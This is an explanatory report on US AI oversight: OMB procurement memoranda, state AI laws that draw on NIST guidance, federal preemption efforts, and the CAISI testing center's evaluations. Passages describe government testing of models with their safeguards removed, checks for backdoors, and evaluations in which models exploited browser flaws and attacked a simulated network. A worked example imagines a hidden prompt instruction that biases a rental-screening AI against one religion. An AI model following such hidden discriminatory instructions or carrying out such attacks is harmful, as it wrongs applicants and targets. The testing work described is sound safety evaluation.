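Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its contracting staff an acquisition letter on the principles in May. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reported a similar memorandum to the Defense Department's acquisition leaders in October. Either department may have had earlier instructions, but OMB's requirements take time to reach the people who write contracts. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

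### What auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, counted 94 current AI requirements as of July 2025. GAO searched five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda for its report *Artificial Intelligence* (September 2025), and included only requirements that still had work due and that applied or had effects across the government.

The 94 duties are spread across agencies. They include OMB's duty to write guidance, the National Science Foundation's duty to support AI research institutes and NIST's duty to update its risk management framework. The total predates M-26-04. GAO did not test whether agencies had met the requirements, and OMB officials declined to meet GAO's auditors.

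GAO's earlier work gives some evidence on compliance. In December 2023, GAO found that agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but that some of their inventories were incomplete or inaccurate. It made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. By July 2025, three agencies had carried out four of the recommendations (11%). Ten agencies had agreed with their recommendations, so disagreement explains only part of the delay.

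No known later GAO report measures compliance with the 2025 memoranda. In September 2026, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) concluded that the agency needed an AI governance board, a strategy for generative AI and better classification of high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). Under M-25-21, major agencies were supposed to convene such boards by July 2025.

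The classification problem may be more serious, because staff will not apply the minimum practices to a use they do not recognize as high-impact. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is a principal basis for decisions on federal loans, and the SBA's main business is backing loans.

The inspector general's report and GAO's figures together give good reason not to assume that agencies comply just because OMB has told them to, although one inspector general's report cannot show compliance across the whole government.

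### Limits of this route

Agencies can lawfully avoid the minimum practices in several ways. A chief AI officer can waive a practice that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". That officer is also responsible for promoting AI in the agency, and so has a reason to grant waivers freely. In response to comments on the 2023 draft, OMB required these officers to recertify waivers every year and publish summaries, and Vought kept both safeguards.

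An agency can also decide that a use is not high-impact. M-25-21 lists hiring and pre-employment screening among the uses agencies should presume to be high-impact. But in August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, said that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside this stricter category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

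OPM's reading is possible because the definition covers only AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision. But if a tool ranks 500 applicants and a manager reads only the top 20 applications, the tool has in effect rejected 480 people, even though the manager chooses whom to hire. Agencies should treat a tool used this way as high-impact, especially since Vought wrote that AI can be high-impact even with human oversight.

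Enforcement inside the government is weak. In 2023, some commenters wanted OMB to tie agencies' funding to compliance. OMB declined to commit to such penalties in advance, noting that the relevant statutes and orders did not specify them. Members of the public cannot easily enforce compliance either, because OMB's memo M-25-21 states that it creates no rights for them. An inspector general can expose a failure and recommend a remedy, but cannot force the agency to adopt it.

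The effect on AI developers depends on how much they sell to the government. A company with no federal customers can ignore all of these memoranda, and one with only a few may decide that the sales don't justify the paperwork. M-25-22 does not cover ordinary commercial products with minor AI features, such as a word processor that corrects grammar. M-26-04 does not require contract terms for models that agencies obtain under free open-source licenses. Agencies often buy models through resellers, and Vought acknowledged that the information agencies get in those cases depends on whether the developer is willing to cooperate.

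Even a large federal supplier has to meet these terms only for what it sells to agencies. It could give the government extra documents and testing access without changing the version it offers to everyone else.

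## How state laws and courts give NIST guidance legal effect, and the federal effort to override them

State laws can apply to companies that sell nothing to the federal government. A legislature can shield companies from liability if they follow NIST guidance, or require companies to publish how they use recognized standards. Courts can consider the guidance when someone sues a company for negligence or deception, even if no statute mentions NIST. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and he singled out a Colorado law that relied heavily on the AI RMF.

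| Law | Role of NIST guidance | Maximum civil penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | Yardstick for a company's risk program, and part of a defense | $20,000 per violation | Repealed before it took effect |
| Texas TRAIGA (2025) | Part of a defense | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day if it continues | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers describe how they use national standards | $1 million per violation | In force since January 1, 2026 |
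| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

### Colorado's safe harbor

Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205, dealt with discrimination by "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions such as hiring or lending. Deployers, the businesses that used these systems, had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable discrimination.

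The Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Amended* (2024), the text of the act, used NIST guidance at two points, one of which was a presumption of reasonable care. The act required each deployer to have a risk management program that was "reasonable considering" the latest version of the AI RMF, ISO 42001 or a comparable framework, as well as the deployer's size and the sensitivity of its data. If a deployer had such a program and met its other duties, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

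The other was a defense for companies that had broken the law. A company had the burden of proving that it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback, internal review or red-teaming, as NIST "defined or used" that last term. It also had to prove that it was "otherwise in compliance with" the latest AI RMF and ISO 42001, or with an accepted alternative. The AI RMF alone could therefore support the risk program but not the defense.

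Both protections applied only when the attorney general sued. A rejected job applicant who sued under an ordinary discrimination law could ignore them.

Colorado never enforced any of this. Governor Jared Polis had signed the act with reservations and urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it, according to the National Law Review. In August 2025 he signed a bill that moved the start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026, Government Technology reported. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the act, arguing that it compelled speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and violated the Equal Protection Clause.

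On April 27, a federal magistrate judge halted enforcement of Colorado's AI bias law until the court ruled on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado's attorney general had joined the request for a pause because legislators were about to rewrite the law.

They did so within three weeks. SB 26-189 passed the House 57–6 and the Senate 34–1, and removed the risk programs aligned with the AI RMF or ISO 42001, according to LawFuel. From January 1, 2027, deployers must instead tell people when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them, explain adverse outcomes, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The attorney general can seek up to $20,000 per violation under the state's consumer protection law, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's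 *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Until 2030, he must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation he considers curable, unless it was knowing or repeated.

The January start is not certain. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the court's order also covers any law that replaced the original act. xAI had until June 11 to renew its request. The case was still open on June 1, according to Gibson's case summary, *xAI v. Weiser* (2026), and there is no known ruling on an injunction.

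### Texas's narrower version

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA) began in December 2024 as a broad bill on high-risk systems, but legislators narrowed it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation*. For private companies, it now mainly bans intentional wrongdoing, such as developing or deploying AI "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" or in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide. A discriminatory effect alone is not enough to prove intent.

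In the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation in one of four ways:

- feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including red-teaming
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review process, if the defendant also "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework

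NIST guidance matters only for the last of these. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA Key Provisions of Texas New Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* describes the provision more broadly, as protecting anyone who substantially complies with the AI RMF or something similar. Under the statute's wording, a defendant that complies but doesn't discover the violation gets no protection. Texas also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, whether or not it follows NIST guidance, so companies have less reason to adopt the profile than Colorado gave them.

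NIST wrote that profile, AI 600-1, because President Biden's 2023 executive order required it. Governor Greg Abbott signed TRAIGA, which gives the profile legal weight in Texas, on June 22, 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order.

Only the attorney general can sue. Penalties run from $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation, from $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one, and from $2,000 to $40,000 for each day a violation continues.

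### A worked example

Suppose a company sells a generative AI tool that summarizes rental applications for Texas landlords. To please a large customer, a product manager adds a hidden instruction to describe applicants of one religion less favorably. The company's internal audit finds the instruction in March. In April, a rejected applicant complains to the attorney general. The case could go like this:

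1. The attorney general sends a written notice of the violation. If the company removes the instruction, documents the fix and changes its internal policies within 60 days, he cannot sue. Many cases would end here.
2. If the company misses the deadline, he can sue. He has to prove that it intended to discriminate, and overcome the presumption of reasonable care.
3. The company produces its dated audit report to show that an internal review found the instruction.
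4. The company shows that it substantially complied with AI 600-1. It could match its records to the profile's suggested actions, such as the minimum performance thresholds in GV-1.3-002, and include the results of its bias tests. It would also explain why it skipped actions that did not fit, such as those on chemical and biological weapons.

TRAIGA does not define "substantially complies", so a judge would have to decide how many of the profile's suggested actions are enough. If a red team had found the instruction, the company could have skipped step 4. Under Colorado's original act, the company would also have had to prove that it had cured the violation and complied with ISO 42001 or an accepted alternative.

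Suppose NIST publishes a new version of the profile in May, with more actions on auditing hidden instructions. TRAIGA does not specify whether "most recent" means the version available when the company launched the tool, when it found the violation or when the case reaches court. Judging the March audit by advice published in May would be unfair. However, the attorney general could argue from the present tense of "complies" that the new version applies, and the act has no transition period. A careful company would keep a dated copy of each version and record when it adopted the changes. It could also rely on another recognized framework until it had adopted them.

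### Objections to borrowing NIST's text

NIST wrote its frameworks to be flexible, which makes them hard to audit. Because the AI RMF sets no level of acceptable risk, an attorney general may struggle to show that a company did too little to manage risk, and a conscientious company cannot be sure it has done enough.

But courts have long applied vague words such as "reasonable", and they could do the same here. Colorado's legislature had also added duties alongside the framework that are easier to check. For example, deployers had to complete an impact assessment with specified contents every year, and the attorney general could demand to see it. Vagueness also does less harm in a safe harbor than in a prohibition, because a company that misjudges the test loses a defense but does not thereby break the law. A large company can still manage this uncertainty more easily than a small one, since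 it can pay lawyers to document its choices.

The more serious objection is that a state cannot control how NIST later revises the text. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. Colorado's legislature wanted to prevent discrimination, but a future AI RMF might have covered the subject less. The act required most alternative frameworks to be "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" its own requirements. It accepted the AI RMF by name, without this test, so even a much weaker edition would have qualified.

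A statute that refers to the "latest version" stays current without the legislature having to amend it whenever NIST improves on the 2023 edition. A better solution would be to name a dated edition and let the attorney general approve later ones. Companies would then know which text applied, and the state could refuse an edition that no longer served the law's purpose.

### California and New York make developers describe their approach

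California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 order. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must write, implement, comply with and publish a safety framework. The framework must describe, among other things, their approach to incorporating "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

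The clause does not name NIST. A developer could leave out NIST's guidance by arguing that voluntary guidance is not a "standard", but it would be awkward to omit the government's best-known work on AI risk. The clause also does not require a developer to adopt anything in particular. A company could write that it had read AI 800-1, NIST's draft guideline on misuse, and used only the parts on testing.

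The requirement to "comply with" the framework matters more. If a developer's framework promises that outside red teams will test every new model under the conditions NIST recommends, skipping the test breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about following the framework. Each developer therefore decides how much of NIST's guidance to make binding on itself, and has a reason to promise little. Publishing the frameworks partly offsets this, because customers and journalists can compare developers' promises.

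SB 53 also allows federal guidance to replace one state duty, the requirement that developers report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with reporting standards at least as strict, and a developer can then follow that instead. Colorado did not apply such an equivalence test to the AI RMF.

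SB 53 counts later stages of training toward the computing threshold, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting up the training. But as with federal reporting, an efficient developer could build a highly capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and SB 53 would not require the developer's framework to cover that model.

New York's RAISE Act has many of the same requirements as California's law, according to *Trump Signs AI Executive Order as States Implement AI Laws*, an analysis from EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education. New York's fines for repeat violations are higher, and its normal deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days.

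### Negligence and deception

NIST guidance can also matter in court when no AI statute applies. A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable company and so caused harm. Courts often let juries consider published standards and industry practice as evidence of what is reasonable, but this evidence is not conclusive for either side. In the 1932 case of *The T.J. Hooper*, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, although few other owners had them, because a whole industry may lag behind what prudence requires.

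Suppose criminals steal a model's weights and use the model to attack a hospital. The hospital's lawyers could point to SP 800-218A, which recommends continuously monitoring weights and limiting access to those who need it. If the developer had done neither, it would have to explain why a reasonable company would have ignored that advice. If it had done both, it would have good evidence that it took care, but it would not be immune from liability. Either way, the hospital would have to prove that better security would have prevented the theft, and that the law makes a developer liable for what a thief does. No known court decision has used the AI RMF or its companion documents to set the standard of care for an AI developer.

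Deception cases depend on what a company has told the public. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, and every state has a similar law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used section 5 against companies that falsely claimed to take part in the Privacy Shield, a program for transferring personal data from Europe, although joining was voluntary. A developer that advertises its product as "aligned with the NIST AI RMF" runs the same risk if it has no records to support the claim.

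State attorneys general have begun to use these general laws against AI developers. On October 14, 2026, eight states each sued OpenAI in their own courts. They alleged that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing and failing to protect minors, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. Arkansas added claims of negligence and defective design. The states want penalties and court orders that could halt testing of advanced AI until OpenAI has specific safeguards. That day, the FTC also reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents on security incidents and safeguards.

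As Zweifel-Keegan describes them, these suits rest on OpenAI's own statements about safety, not on NIST guidance. But a court deciding whether testing was adequate will need something to compare it with, and NIST's documents are free and were not written for the lawsuit. Associated Press' *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) reports that in November four nonprofits sued five leading developers to freeze work on new models, alleging violations of California law. That case could also raise the question of whether testing was adequate.

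### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. The order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and told agencies to act against "onerous" state laws until Congress passed one.

The order does not cancel any state law. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, valid federal law overrides, or preempts, conflicting state law. Congress can preempt by statute, and an agency can do so by regulation if Congress has given it the power. A president's statement of policy has no such effect, so state AI laws remain enforceable until a court or Congress acts, as the law firm ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explained. Trump instead told several agencies to use powers they already had:

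| Instruction | Deadline | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: set up a task force to challenge state AI laws | January 10, 2026 | Set up in January; joined xAI's Colorado suit in April |
| Commerce Department: publish a review naming onerous laws | March 11, 2026 | No confirmed publication |
| Commerce Department: set conditions on leftover broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Guidance still pending on June 30 |
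| FTC: explain when its statute preempts state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Unclear |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a national disclosure standard | 90 days after Commerce names the onerous laws | Unclear |
| White House advisers: recommend preemptive legislation | None | Framework published in March 2026 |

**Litigation.** On April 24, the Justice Department moved to join xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that Colorado violated the Equal Protection Clause by requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups and by exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. This argument rests on the Constitution, so its strength does not depend on the executive order.

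Colorado replaced its act before the court could rule, so the federal government gained a practical success but no precedent. According to LexBlog, federal influence on the changes was clear, but business pressure and the governor's working group were the main causes, and the effort to amend the act began before the order.

In November 2026, the Justice Department announced a broader Super Intelligence Task Force that will absorb the litigation unit (Stanciuc, 2026, *US Justice Department sets up AI task force*). Trump had given that unit the "sole responsibility" of challenging state laws. The new task force also leads the department's work on AI-related crime, so it may give state laws less attention.

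The Commerce Department's review of state AI laws was supposed to guide the rest of the campaign by identifying laws that make models alter "truthful outputs" or that compel disclosure in violation of the First Amendment. California's SB 53 could fall into the second group. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* dates the review to March 11 and lists both Colorado's act and SB 53 among its targets, but no reliable source confirms this. Tech Jack Solutions, writing around the deadline, could not confirm the review's contents either.

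**Funding.** States had committed about half of the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program's $42.45 billion to building internet networks, according to S&P Global. Trump wanted states with onerous AI laws to lose access to the remaining money, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Because Congress created the program and set its terms, affected states could argue that federal law does not let an agency add an unrelated condition about AI. On June 30, the program's head told a House subcommittee that about $20 billion would be subject to new guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). The guidance was by then more than three months late.

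The risk of losing federal money can influence states even before anyone settles the legal question. When Abbott signed TRAIGA, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with federal funds at stake. In his signing statement, he instructed state agencies to make sure Texas would not lose federal money if the ban became law.

Trump told the FTC to explain when its ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The theory is that a model altered to satisfy a state would deceive its users. This could apply to a law that made a chatbot misstate facts, but a hiring tool's score is a prediction, and correcting a biased prediction does not obviously deceive anyone. The FTC's answer would also be a policy statement, not a rule, so the administration would be trying to override state law with guidance that courts could find persuasive but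 would not have to follow.

The FCC's 90 days start only when Commerce publishes the list of laws from its review. The FCC would also have to find a basis for regulating AI models in statutes that Congress wrote for telephone, broadcast and cable companies.

### One national standard or fifty states

Trump argued that fifty sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, and that some states in effect regulate beyond their borders. Both points have some merit. A developer usually offers the same model across the country, so the strictest large state can set the terms for everyone. States also enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50% more than the year before, according to figures that S&P Global cites. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states continued to enact such laws after the order.

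The argument that state laws burden start-ups is weaker against some of these laws. California's framework duty applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million, and Colorado's original act exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its risk program. References to the same NIST documents and ISO standards also make state laws more alike, so one set of records can help a company in several states.

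The main argument for keeping state law is that Congress has not passed a general AI law to replace it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested each federal step since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States can also correct their own mistakes, as Colorado's legislature did when it replaced an act that the state's governor considered too complex.

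In September 2026, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026). Supporting a national law does not necessarily mean wanting to remove state laws first. A single federal standard would be easier for developers to follow and could directly make NIST's guidance mandatory. Preempting state laws without setting a federal standard would save companies some compliance costs but also remove the statutes that give many of them a legal reason to use that guidance. Companies would still face negligence and consumer protection suits under general laws, which Executive Order 14365 does not target.

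## Government testing by agreement: the Commerce Department's AI testing center

State laws can require a developer to publish how it tests its models. The federal government also tests models, at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center within NIST. CAISI cannot require anyone to provide a model. It can download models with public weights, and for the others it relies on voluntary agreements with developers.

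### Three names

The Commerce Department announced the center as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and launched it in February 2024. Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) describes it as established under President Biden's 2023 executive order. NIST's August 2024 announcement, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, uses the more careful phrase "established following" the order. Biden had assigned NIST work on testing and red-teaming but had not ordered an institute, and Congress had not created one. The Secretary of Commerce set it up as an office inside an existing agency, so a later Secretary could rename and redirect it with a press release.

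| Name | Since | Stated mission |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025 | Be industry's main contact in government for testing, look for national security risks, and compare American and foreign models |
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | Autumn 2026 | No known change |

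The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the first change on June 3, 2025. In it, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The office's guidance, however, had always been voluntary.

The Commerce Department statement listed more specific duties. CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for backdoors and other hidden behavior in foreign adversaries' AI systems, and help resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 added checking Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

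Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the core mission continuing under a new name. MacKenzie was right about the testing of American models, which continued under the same kind of agreement. But most of the model evaluations CAISI has published since then are of Chinese models, which fits Carvao's reading.

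The second change followed President Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reported his order on September 30. By mid-October, news agencies were using the center's new name.

### How a testing agreement works

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated the first two agreements, which a spokesperson described as "ongoing", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

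No full text of an agreement is known to be public. The most detailed official account is NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which leaves some important terms open:

| Term | What is known |
|---|---|
| Parties | CAISI and one developer |
| Access before release | Major new models, often with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Access after release | Further testing and joint research |
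| Testers | CAISI, sometimes with experts from other agencies, and in classified settings if needed |
| If CAISI finds a danger | It gives the developer feedback; no known duty to fix the problem or delay release |
| Publication | No public rule on what CAISI may release |
| Leaving | No public procedure |

CAISI asks for models without their usual safeguards because, when a model refuses a request, testers learn little about what it could do if someone got around the safeguards or stole the weights.

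In return, developers get tests they would struggle to run themselves. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that some risks are difficult for anyone but the government to measure, such as whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. A developer cannot check its model against information it isn't allowed to see. Lutnick's 2025 statement had put CAISI in charge of unclassified evaluations only, so the 2026 agreements expanded what it could offer by providing for classified testing.

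If a test goes badly, the developer decides what to do. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that nobody at the AI companies or elsewhere in the federal government is legally obliged to listen to CAISI. Other offices have stronger powers. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models. CAISI appears to have tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer found little sign that the results influenced the decision.

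*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the 2024 memoranda as not legally binding, so a developer could presumably stop sharing models without being sued for breach of contract. But doing so would risk angering a government that is also a customer and controls the developer's exports. The same would apply to the later agreements if they take the same form, which NIST has not confirmed.

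The White House had NIST's May announcement deleted within days, saying it would conflict with an executive order that Trump planned to sign, according to Gold's August 2026 CNN report, *‘It feels like early COVID’*. There is no sign that the agreements ended. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models.

### A Chinese model: DeepSeek V4 Pro

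CAISI does not need an agreement to test an open-weight model. For NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), CAISI staff ran the Chinese model on rented cloud chips in April 2026, using the settings DeepSeek recommended. They first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure they had set the model up correctly.

CAISI then compared it with three American models on nine benchmarks in five fields. These are the results on six of the benchmarks for the two stronger American models:

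| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from a sample) |
| PortBench | Rewriting software tools in another programming language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
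| GPQA-Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Competition mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |

To combine such scores, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

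p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ), the model has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, giving the five fields equal weight. It then converts the abilities to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success.

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. Each 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so the 460-point gap makes GPT-5.5's odds about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

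CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. The models' results are close in mathematics and science but far apart on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set that CAISI used are not public, so a developer could not easily have trained on the answers. That makes them better evidence of general ability than a well-known benchmark, but outsiders cannot repeat the PortBench test and have to trust CAISI's results.

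There are some reasons to trust CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones that favored American models after seeing the scores. It also reported that V4 Pro cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had described DeepSeek's models as behind on both cost and performance. If CAISI only wanted to promote American products, it would have had good reason to leave out the newer finding.

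### Testing with developers' help: the Kimi K3 comparison

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. Few of the results are public. One public result, on NIST's list of the center's updates, comes from a joint test that the center and its British counterpart ran before a model's release in late 2024.

In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with those of leading American models. They ran the closed American models with system-level safeguards disabled. Normally, only a developer can disable these safeguards, so the comparison must have depended on the American companies' help.

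The first test, ExploitBench, used 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The model had to turn each known flaw into a working attack. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target's machine. The strongest American models achieved this on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did not achieve it on any.

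In the second test, each model attacked a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models had done so in six and seven.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reasonably concludes from that one success that Kimi K3 can attack a small, poorly defended network by itself if someone gives it initial access and tells it to. A real company might defend itself better, because the simulated network had no defenders and nothing happened when the model set off an alarm. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

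The institutes published on July 23, a week after the model's release and four days before the date by which Moonshot planned to release the weights. Security staff therefore had a warning before anyone could download the model. In this quick evaluation, however, the institutes ran only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone.

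### A partial halt to publication

That assessment appeared six weeks after the administration had reportedly told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government carried out Trump's June order on frontier models. The Wall Street Journal reported the instruction on June 9 and named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who gave it, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The stated concern was that criminals could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

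Secrecy is reasonable for details that could help an attacker. But a summary with scores, like the one on Kimi K3, reveals much less and can help companies choose a model.

Members of both parties objected. Budd (2026), a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI had shown businesses the security flaws in DeepSeek's models. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman from California, asked why CAISI's latest evaluations no longer covered propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The Action Plan had directed CAISI to study this and to publish the results "as appropriate".

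The halt was never complete. CAISI also reported on two models from the Chinese company Z.ai over the summer. In November, the Associated Press wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, but by early December NIST's list included new work under the CAISSI name: practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, open for comment until February 22, 2027. Information about American models has remained scarce. The White House also does not plan to publish its framework for testing them, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

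### Thirty people and no permanent director

CAISI has a staff of roughly 30. The Associated Press puts its budget at $10 million a year, counting only the money Congress appropriates. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026 because it also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The UK institute has more than three times the staff, and both outlets' comparisons imply that its budget is between $80 million and $90 million.

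The difference may be visible in developers' documents. Transformer reports that OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. This is weak evidence, since CAISI may have reported problems privately or spent its time on classified questions. Still, a staff of 30 cannot examine every major release from five large developers in depth while also tracking Chinese models and writing guidelines.

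CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director:

- **April 2026:** The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer reported that hostility toward Anthropic was part of the reason.
- **July 2026:** His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. Khanna's letter calls this a resignation but also cites reports that the White House had forced him out.
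- **Since July:** Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has run CAISI as acting director alongside his main job. It still had no permanent head in early November.

Senior technical staff may be leaving too. In July, Transformer listed Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as CAISI's head of AI safety. A month later, CNN called him the center's former senior technical adviser.

This turnover is a particular problem for CAISI because it works by agreement. A regulator keeps its legal powers when its top post is vacant, but CAISI has to persuade companies to hand over their most valuable unreleased products, and its director is best placed to do that. A House bill would give CAISI a basis in statute but would not by itself fill the post.

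### Reporting to the White House

On October 12, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Reuters relayed the report in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) but could not immediately reach the White House or the Commerce Department for comment. A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick himself had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage CAISI six months earlier.

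On November 8, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement. Two former officials said that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, carried by ABC News, 2026). It is unclear whether this is a weaker form of the October plan or a separate step.

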